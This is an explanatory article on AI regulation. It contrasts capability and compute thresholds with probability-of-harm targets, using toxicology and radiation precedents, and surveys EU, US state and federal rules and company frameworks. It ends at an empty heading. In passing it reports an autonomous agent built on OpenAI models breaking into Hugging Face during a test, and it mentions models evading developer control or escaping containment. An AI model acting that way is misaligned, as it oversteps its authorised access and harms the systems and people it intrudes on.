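# Capability thresholds and probability-of-harm targets in AI regulation

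## What is the difference between a no-effect threshold and a probability-of-harm target?

Governments and technology companies have begun to set limits on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on "frontier" systems, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable yet built. The limits address risks such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escaping human control. Rule-makers can set a limit in two ways. They can choose a level of capability or computing power and exempt systems below it, assuming that weaker systems add no significant harm. Or they can cap the probability of a harm of a stated size. Older fields of safety regulation use both methods. Toxicologists derive permitted doses of many chemicals from a dose at which they observed no harm, while aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum frequency for disasters.

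At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The definitions that followed are still largely qualitative or capability-based, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

### Risk, expected harm and a cap on probability

In safety work, "risk" means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it this way (European Commission, *Article 3*). Some standards use the word more broadly. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower safety definition for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect life.

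"Combined" can mean several things. The simplest reading is expected harm: the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all the harms considered. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write it as

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where E runs over the possible harmful events, P(E) is the probability of each and s(E) its severity. A 30 percent chance of losing 1,000 euros and a 70 percent chance of losing nothing gives an expected harm of 300 euros. The sum has a blind spot, as Gasiola and colleagues point out: an extreme harm with a very low probability can come out looking like a minor risk. One chance in a million of a million deaths scores the same as one certain death.

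A probability-of-harm target limits how likely a harm of a stated size may be in a stated period. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites these figures and sketches an AI version, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

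The word "rise" makes this a limit on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues want the added risk expressed in absolute terms, since a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. The target does not specify where harm begins. Whoever sets it above zero accepts some chance of harm and states how large that chance may be.

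### Where the no-effect threshold comes from

A no-effect threshold is a level of exposure or capability below which a rule treats the added harm as zero. The idea comes from toxicology, which describes a hazard by its dose-response curve, the relation between the amount of the hazard and the harm it causes. For many poisons, toxicologists assume that the curve stays at zero up to some dose and then rises. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) that such thresholds exist because the body can compensate for some damage. When many cells do the same job, a chemical may have to destroy a large number of them before any effect appears. Thresholds vary from person to person, and a population's threshold is that of its most sensitive member.

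Nobody can observe that threshold directly, so regulators work from experiments. Researchers give groups of animals different doses and compare them with an untreated group. The highest tested dose at which they find no significant harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. The regulator then divides:

permitted daily dose = NOAEL ÷ safety factor

The usual safety factor is 100, the product of a factor of ten in case humans are more sensitive than the test animals and another ten for differences among humans. Dividing by this factor deliberately leaves a gap, called a safety margin, between the limit and the level at which harm is expected.

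EPA gave a hypothetical example. Rats receive a chemical for 90 days at 1, 5 or 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. At 25 milligrams they develop enlarged, fatty livers and gain 20 percent less weight than untreated animals. At 5 milligrams they gain 2 percent less, which is statistically significant, but the assessors consider it biologically unimportant, so the NOAEL is 5 milligrams. Because the study was short, the assessors apply a third factor of ten, which raises the divisor to 1,000. They then lower it to 800 because the study used a large number of animals. Dividing 5 by 800 gives a permitted dose of about 0.006 milligrams per kilogram per day.

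So even in toxicology, a "no-effect" level can contain a judgement about which effects count. The permitted dose is also an estimate, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of ten, and EPA warned against treating it as a sharp boundary or concluding that every dose below it is free of risk. EPA's *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023), on a group of industrial chemicals, still lists the NOAEL among the starting points for a limit, alongside doses that come from quantitative modelling.

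For chemicals that cause cancer, EPA assumed something else. A few molecular events in a single cell can start a tumour, so in theory every exposure carries some chance of one. The linear no-threshold model, which regulators commonly use for radiation, adds a definite shape: harm falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose. It has competitors, and Crease (2023), in *How sound is the model used to establish safe radiation levels?*, reports serious doubts about its validity. With d for the dose, T for the threshold and k for a constant, the two assumptions are:

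- with a threshold, harm = 0 for every d up to T, and rises beyond it;
- with the linear model, harm = k × d for every d.

The two differ most when many people each receive a very small dose. Suppose a million people take a dose that, on the linear model, gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. The model then predicts one case. If there is a true threshold above that dose, it will cause no cases, even if a billion people take it.

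### From doses to capabilities

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, for example at helping with a cyberattack, at which a rule requires extra safeguards or a halt. In Koessler and colleagues' account, the developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold or has adequate safeguards. A capability threshold acts as a no-effect threshold when the developer has no extra duties below it. Capability is usually linked to harm through uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when a given AI system helps. Below the threshold, the rule treats uplift as nil or too slight to matter.

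Two different positions can lead to the same rule, word for word. One is the factual claim that models below a certain capability add no harm, however many people use them. The other is the judgement that they add some harm, but an acceptable amount.

Public descriptions of the AI Act's lowest tier show how easy it is to confuse the two. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Risk levels* that most AI applications, including spam filters and computer games, "do not present particular risks", which is close to a no-harm claim. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the same tier as lawmakers' judgement that the remaining risk was small enough to accept, because the burdens of regulating it would outweigh the benefits. Company policies can also imply that some risk is small enough to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy whose "High" threshold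 covers capabilities that "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm, so capabilities below it could still add to those routes insignificantly.

One well-documented case in which a model below the threshold made a serious attack possible would disprove the claim that such models cause no harm. It would not necessarily disprove the claim that their risk is small enough, because that depends on how many such cases to expect and how bad they would be. Anyone who defends a threshold by saying the remaining risk is small enough therefore has something like a probability-of-harm target in mind, whether or not they have written it down. The UK nuclear regulators wrote theirs down, but according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has yet specified in measurable terms what "acceptable risk" means.

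The analogy with poisons is also incomplete. A permitted dose limits how much people take in, and EPA compares it with an estimate of what they actually receive. Capability is more like a chemical's potency than the quantity consumed, so a capability threshold by itself doesn't limit how many people use a model or how often. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges a related weakness, which is that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release.

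### Curve, unit and consequence

Disputes about thresholds often mix up three questions. The first is whether harm begins only at some level of capability or rises from the start, which is a matter of fact, however hard it is to establish. The second is whether a rule should set its limit in terms of computing power, capability or probability, which depends a good deal on what people can measure. The third is what should happen when a system crosses that limit, which is a policy decision.

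Whether harm has a no-effect threshold, what a regulatory threshold should measure, and what should happen when a system crosses it are separate questions. A regulator may believe that harm rises smoothly from zero and still set a capability threshold, because testers can measure capability more easily than risk. The AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations used to train a model. Crossing it brings further duties rather than a ban, and the threshold does not imply that a model just under it is harmless. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter for closer scrutiny. They also suggest that crossing a probability threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, rather than to stop.

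A no-effect threshold and a probability-of-harm target are not strictly opposites. The threshold assumes there is a level below which no harm occurs, while the target expresses the limit as a probability of harm. They conflict in practice because a regulator who assumes a safe level can stop asking how probable harm is below it.

The term "risk threshold" obscures this difference. Koessler and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, use it for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The phrase sounds like a point at which risk begins, but risk below the limit is accepted, so a risk threshold in this sense is a probability-of-harm target. Koessler and colleagues noted that OpenAI had used the term for thresholds defined by capabilities, and some writers have applied it to the boundaries between the AI Act's categories. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of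 an expert meeting with almost the same title as Koessler and colleagues' paper, uses the term for several types of threshold and adds that no universally accepted definitions exist. It therefore helps to check whether a document's risk threshold is measured in capabilities, probability of harm or something else.

### Two systems in opposite order

The two rules can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. System X is just below a capability threshold and is used a billion times a year, with a 1 in 100 million chance of serious harm per use. System Y is above the threshold and is used only a million times a year, with a 1 in 1 million chance of equally serious harm per use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success.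 Applying the same method here, and counting each serious harm as one, gives an expected 10 harms a year from X and 1 from Y.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the capability scale | just below the line | above the line |
| Chance of serious harm per use | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Uses per year | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Expected serious harms per year | 10 | 1 |
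| Chance of at least one in a year, if uses are independent | over 99.99% | about 63% |

Under the capability threshold, X can go ahead without extra requirements, while Y needs safeguards or must be halted. Under any rule based on harm per year, X is worse because people use it a thousand times as often, although it is a hundred times safer per use. A cap of two expected serious harms a year would therefore block X and allow Y. The two systems would cause equal expected harm if X were used 100 million times a year.

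Which system ranks as worse depends on the period the target covers. A cap on the chance of harm per use would rank Y as worse, as the capability threshold does. Gasiola and colleagues describe this ambiguity in the AI Act's definition of risk. The chance that a single interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year may be far higher. They worry that companies will choose whichever reading suits them.

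Accounting for severity can reverse the order again. If each harm from Y were twenty times as bad as one from X, Y's expected harm would be 20 against X's 10, and the capability threshold would have identified the system with the greater expected harm. Defenders of the threshold can fairly reply that they set it with rare and very large harms in mind.

They can also reply that if X really were below a no-effect threshold, its chance of adding harm would be zero per use, so even a billion uses would add no expected harm. The example produces ten expected harms only because it gives X a small chance of adding harm each time. A no-harm claim, if true, holds at any scale of use, while a judgement that the risk is small enough has to be made again whenever the number of users grows.

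Real policies already differ in this way. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, so the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's. A regulator could also adopt a mixed rule that uses both a threshold and a probability-of-harm target and specifies how they relate. For instance, it might use a capability threshold to decide which systems need a full risk estimate, and a yearly cap to decide which of those go ahead. This rule would still miss X, which never reaches the capability threshold. To catch it, the regulator would have to count uses as well, or set the threshold low enough that even a billion uses of a system below it would stay under the cap.

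## Which kind of rule do AI laws and company policies use?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between a capability threshold and a probability-of-harm target. The AI laws passed by late 2026 use computing power, and sometimes money, to determine which developers have duties. American lawmakers also specify a size of harm, which determines the risks those duties cover. They leave developers to decide when a model's risk becomes unacceptable, and most use a capability threshold. No rule in the table below caps the probability of a harm at a stated figure.

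The company rows cover cyberattacks only and follow the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026. Anthropic's bill is a leaked draft.

| Rule | What the line measures | Where it lies | Below the line | Who measures | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | computing power used in training | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | no systemic-risk duties, unless the European Commission designates the model | the developer | testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
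| EU Code of Practice | mainly capability, in tiers | wherever the developer sets it | the developer may go ahead | the developer | more safeguards, or no release |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | size of harm | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | the risk does not count as catastrophic | the developer | the developer must plan for the risk and publish the plan |
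| Anthropic's draft federal bill | size and imminence of harm | the same figures, from three causes | the government cannot use the bill to block the model | outside evaluators, the Commerce Department, then a federal court | the court may suspend the model |
| OpenAI's policy (April 2025) | capability | two described levels, "High" and "Critical" | no extra safeguards | OpenAI | extra safeguards |
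| Google DeepMind's policy (September 2025) | added expected harm | "severe scale" | no extra safeguards | Google DeepMind | extra safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | nothing | no cyber threshold | does not apply | Anthropic still runs tests | no promised consequence |

### Europe: a compute threshold, then criteria the developer writes

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm that could spread widely across the EU. Lawmakers presume that a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical intrusion.

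A developer can work out the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens would be almost exactly at the European threshold.

The threshold only determines which developers have duties. To address the risk itself, developers can follow the Code of Practice, whose final text the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, though CSET notes that signatories face less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to continue developing,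 selling or using the model.

Under the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers define risk tiers by what a model can do and can choose whether to add estimates of risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer assessing a model before release should compare each risk with the tiers it set in advance and work out how far its safeguards reduce that risk. It should then quantify the safety margin, accounting for gaps in its tests and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

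A company could set a capability threshold by writing "we will not release a model that can carry out a complete attack on a corporate network without help". It could add a probability-of-harm target by writing "or if the chance that the model contributes to a billion-dollar attack within a year exceeds 1 in 10,000". The target alone would not satisfy the Code, which requires capability tiers for a specified list of risks that includes cyberattacks. The Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, but neither that definition nor the Code requires anyone to state a probability.

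Under the Code, developers should normally use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and those who want to do less must show that a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This is closer than the compute threshold to how toxicologists treat a no-effect level, where somebody has to show the absence of harm. A developer whose model falls below 10<sup>25</sup> operations generally doesn't have to show anything about systemic risk.

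### American state laws: a size of harm without a probability

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

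California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This is only part of a probability-of-harm target, because lawmakers specified the size of the harm but not a period or a probability. California's definition uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability. A one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar attack would surely qualify. It is unclear whether a one-in-100,000 chance would, and developers are the first to make that judgment.

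Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. Suppose a model helps criminals carry out a hundred separate attacks in a year, each causing $50 million in damage. The total is $5 billion, but each attack is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the risk would not count as catastrophic on property damage alone. A limit on expected harm per year would count the combined damage from all the attacks.

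New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule in its 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This limited risk directly, as a probability-of-harm target does, but without setting a number. Amendments that brought the act into line with California's law removed the ban. LawAI, a legal think tank, now mentions the two laws together as examples of transparency and incident-reporting requirements.

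CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, reflected in Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, that regulation should centre on developers writing and publishing safety frameworks. A state that enforces a company's framework also enforces whichever kind of rule the company chose to put in it, so the company's wording is unusually important.

The argument for exempting smaller companies from these laws is that the risk they pose is small, though not zero. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, it supported the exemptions because such companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. It gave no figure for that likelihood.

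### Anthropic's draft: the same figures as a test for blocking a model

On 16 October 2026, Politico disclosed a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would use California's harm figures, which determine what a company must plan for in that state, to determine when the government may block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could do so only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and the harm would exceed one of those figures. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

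Independent evaluators, the Commerce Department and a federal judge would all have to agree before a model was suspended. The evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would review the company and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

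Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would not have to defer to either and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

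The bill's requirement that the danger be "imminent" may be harder to meet than its harm figures. If specialists put the chance of a model helping someone to kill 10,000 people within the next two years at 5 percent, the expected harm is 500 deaths, ten times the number in the bill. Yet a judge could reasonably doubt that the danger is imminent. If the rule instead capped the chance of such an attack at one in a thousand, a judge who trusted the estimate would find that the model exceeded the cap.

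Critics have also attacked the harm figures. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this breach would not have met the thresholds, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law firm Baker Botts similarly notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on that scale.

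The draft's test concerns harm that might happen, so the example is weaker than it looks because it covers only harm that did happen. An agent that breaks into another company's systems could be good evidence of an imminent risk of much larger harm, even if the break-in itself does little damage. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft also requires reporting when a model breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems. Mowshowitz's objection is still a good one against the blocking power, since Commerce would have to persuade a judge to infer a billion-dollar danger from a much smaller event.

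Cimino said the figures came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz calls them a compromise between people who wanted lower thresholds and companies that wanted higher ones. Neither traces them to an estimate of how much harm a society should tolerate. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's firmest promise is to rewrite the wording on which state laws the bill would override, not the figures.

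Anthropic had published the ideas behind the draft in June. According to Quartz (2026), that proposal covered models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but only from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* identified four dangers, the fourth being AI systems that automate AI research and so amplify the other three. The draft addresses this fourth danger elsewhere but does not include it among the causes that would allow a judge to suspend a model. This may be because automated research would cause harm only through the other three dangers, perhaps much later, so it fits poorly with a test of imminent harm.

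### Lines drawn in money

Two rival federal bills rely more openly on the size of the company or its product. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would scale its requirements to the size of the developer. These requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

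The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has two financial tests. The computing used to train the system must have cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order such a system slowed or shut down after an incident.

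Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, and OpenAI had not released the model. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many people use a system, which a capability threshold does not measure, but it doesn't show what a system still in the laboratory can do.

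### Is computing power a good enough proxy?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, because it is only one of the things that make a model capable and its link to capability keeps changing. Suppose training a model that can run a damaging cyberattack takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today, and better methods halve that number every year. In two years, training a model with the same ability would take 0.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the European threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without adding training operations, by giving it software tools or more time to work on each problem. And a small model trained on specialised data, such as the genetic sequences of viruses, may be more dangerous in its field than a much larger general model.

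Defenders accept most of this but reply that the threshold is only a first filter. LawAI, in comments on a report by a California policy group, called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" for deciding which models a law should cover, and described capability evaluations as a particularly promising complement. It also recommended exemptions, tiers of duties, regular reviews and a named body able to update the definition. Koessler and colleagues held much the same view of compute. The European threshold worked well as a filter at first. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), it captured every frontier model that existed when the Code appeared, though the figure might change.

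Testing the models that a first filter catches can correct only one kind of error. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer spends money on tests and the tests clear it. But nobody has a duty to test a dangerous model that the filter misses. A first filter can therefore be a crude proxy for risk as long as it errs on the side of catching too many models. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will do this less and less as training methods improve, because developers will need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

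The effect of a dollar threshold also changes as prices change. If cloud prices halve, the $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act will buy twice as many operations, so developers could build larger models without reaching it. LawAI's advice about updating thresholds matters more than the choice of starting figure, and Hashim finds Anthropic's draft weakest on updating. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need a new act of Congress.

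### Company policies: mostly capability, with one exception on cyberattacks

Many of the company frameworks that these laws refer to date from the Seoul summit of 2024. Developers who signed the commitments there promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A footnote let them define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

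Most company policies use capability thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve published policies in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, it found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. METR cautioned, however, that each policy has its own approach to managing risk.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe much the same danger differently in their cyber thresholds. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, a model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A "Critical" model must be able to do far more without human help, such as finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world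 systems.

Google DeepMind calls its threshold for cyber attacks a critical capability level but defines it by consequences. A model reaches the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, ten attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. A new model can automate the attack from start to finish, and successes rise to fifteen a year. Under OpenAI's wording, testers have to determine whether the model can automate such an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It can, so it is rated High, even if no criminal ever gets access to it. Under Google DeepMind's wording, evaluators have to estimate the five extra successes, which cost $250 million a year, and then decide whether that is "severe scale". The policy's cyber threshold gives no figure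 for "severe", so two evaluators with identical estimates could disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind's threshold is therefore the closest of the three companies' to a limit on risk, but it is not a probability-of-harm target because it does not limit the probability of harm of any given size.

The companies also differ on what they compare a model with. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's cyber levels have no stated baseline. Elsewhere in its policy, OpenAI uses marginal risk to account for what other developers do. A baseline without generative AI doesn't change when rivals release new models, but if a company measures its model against rival AI systems already on the market, the added risk shrinks each time a rival releases something more dangerous. *Evaluating AI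 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and that their standards could weaken together as a result.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold to compare. In version 2.2 of its policy, it described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as potentially serious, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, as part of a wider rewrite in February 2026. The company still tests for cyber abilities but no longer promises that any result will trigger safeguards.

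Two other developers used different rules in 2025. Meta started from catastrophic scenarios and would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of them if Meta could not reduce the risk. xAI used test scores, and aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions that they should refuse. This rate measures how often a safeguard fails in a test. The probability of harm also depends on how many people ask and what they can do with an answer.

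Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Many of the criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept.

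SaferAI wants companies to express risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, so its criteria put companies that rely on capability thresholds at a disadvantage. That cannot fully explain the low scores, because the researchers also found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable conditions, quantitative or qualitative. A capability threshold can easily have such conditions, for example a list of tasks and a pass mark.

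The scores cover companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more careful in practice. But the written framework is what California can enforce, and SaferAI's researchers consider it legally unclear what would count as violating it. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards against "severe" risks, a prosecutor has to establish what both words mean before proving the company broke its promise.

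## Is it reasonable to assume a safe level of capability?

Regulators of chemicals and radiation have long had to decide when they can assume that a small exposure does no harm. They decide mainly by looking at how the hazard causes harm. The same approach works for AI, but it gives different answers for different harms.

### Chemicals: the mechanism decides

EPA assumes a threshold for most poisons but not, by default, for chemicals that cause cancer. It usually has data on these chemicals only at high exposures, so it assumes that the risk falls in a straight line to zero as exposure falls to zero. Under guidelines it proposed in 1996, EPA does this when the evidence supports a straight line or is too thin to tell. To depart from the default, EPA needs adequate data on the chemical's "mode of action", the biological route by which the chemical causes tumours.

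Whether a chemical has a safe dose depends on how it causes cancer. The assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, suits chemicals that damage DNA directly. Other chemicals cause tumours by killing so many cells that the tissue has to regrow quickly. Doses too low to set off that regrowth do not raise the cancer risk.

The regulation of chloroform in drinking water tested this policy. Water suppliers add chlorine to kill microbes, and the chlorine produces chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a health goal for each contaminant, at a level where no known or anticipated harm occurs, and then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. In 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data pointing to a threshold.

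By 1998 an expert panel had concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a certain range of doses, and EPA had come to agree that it evidently does so by killing cells. EPA calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion for cancer alone, with a 1,000-fold safety margin, then proposed 300 because liver damage starts at lower doses. That December it nevertheless kept the goal at zero, saying it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board further before abandoning a long-held policy.

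Chemical manufacturers sued, and in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (D.C. Cir. 2000) a federal appeals court struck down EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. The Safe Drinking Water Act required EPA to use the best available science, and the judges found that EPA had overridden its own scientific findings. EPA had also argued that it was still revising an assumption about how much chloroform people get from drinking water, which could lower the goal from 300 parts per billion to 70. The judges replied that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70 over 300, but not zero, which was outside that range. EPA then withdrew the zero goal.

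The opinion also mentions a hazardous-waste site where EPA had set a clean-up goal of 6 parts per billion for chloroform. EPA assumed that no dose was safe and accepted a cancer risk of one in a million, which is a probability-of-harm target. If risk is proportional to dose, as EPA assumed there, the risk would be about 12 in a million at 70 parts per billion and 50 in a million at 300. If chloroform has a threshold above those levels, both risks are zero. The choice between these assumptions therefore changed the permissible amount by a factor of 12 to 50.

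AI rules reverse EPA's default for carcinogens, which is to assume that no level is safe. A developer whose model falls below a capability threshold usually does not have to show that the model is harmless, and nobody has to explain why harm should start at that level. A regulator who followed EPA's practice would want evidence about the mechanism of harm before assuming a safe level. But the chloroform ruling limits this caution, because the judges did not let EPA ignore good evidence for a threshold once it had some.

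### Radiation: fixed levels without a safe dose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes a safe dose of radiation for some harms but not for others. Some injuries, such as skin damage, appear only above a dose that researchers can identify, so the NRC sets a limit some way below it. For cancer, it has relied since 1991 on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds risk in proportion to its size.

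The NRC adopted the model for cancer as a policy choice. It acknowledged in 1991 that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. A few extra deaths from a tiny dose are hard to detect because cancer is so common. By an estimate the NRC cites, one American in five will die of a solid tumour. Studies of atomic-bomb survivors and other exposed groups find risk proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray, which for gamma rays is roughly a hundred times the yearly US limit for the public. Below that dose, the evidence is too noisy to show whether radiation causes cancer.

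At a public meeting in July 2025, some presenters called the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk inappropriate for low doses, while others said that recent science still supports it, according to the American Institute of Physics. Biology partly supports the sceptics, since cells detect and repair damaged DNA. But NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold would exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track of radiation could not do any damage, and they thought both unlikely.

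A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC concludes that if there is a safe dose of radiation, it is no higher than 1 rem. Workers may receive 5 rem a year, so their limit would be above the safe dose even if one existed. The NRC chose this limit so that a radiation worker's probability of dying from cancer caused by the job would be about the same as the probability of death in other industries.

The political dispute is mostly about the principle, long part of US rules, that operators must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. It follows from the model, because if every dose carries some risk, reducing a dose that is already legal still does some good. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm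 Pillsbury.

The NRC's own proposal, announced in July 2026, would remove ALARA but keep the linear model, because the agency found no scientific basis for a "go/no-go" system in which any dose below the limit counts as safe. Operators would instead have to take stronger precautions as doses passed a series of fixed levels below the limit. *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court, since the NRC had reached the same conclusion about the science in a review that ended in 2021.

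Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts the NRC's science but opposes its policy. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), he says that without ALARA, workers and the public could receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". The NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year and replies that ALARA no longer had a reasonable stopping point. The nuclear industry's trade association says operators will keep reducing doses anyway, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*.

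If the linear model is right, higher doses below the limit would mean more cancers, as Lyman says. The model doesn't establish whether preventing those cancers is worth the cost. The NRC's proposal is a useful precedent for AI because the agency wants to attach duties to fixed levels while denying that anything below them is known to be safe.

### Does a chain of hard steps create a safe level?

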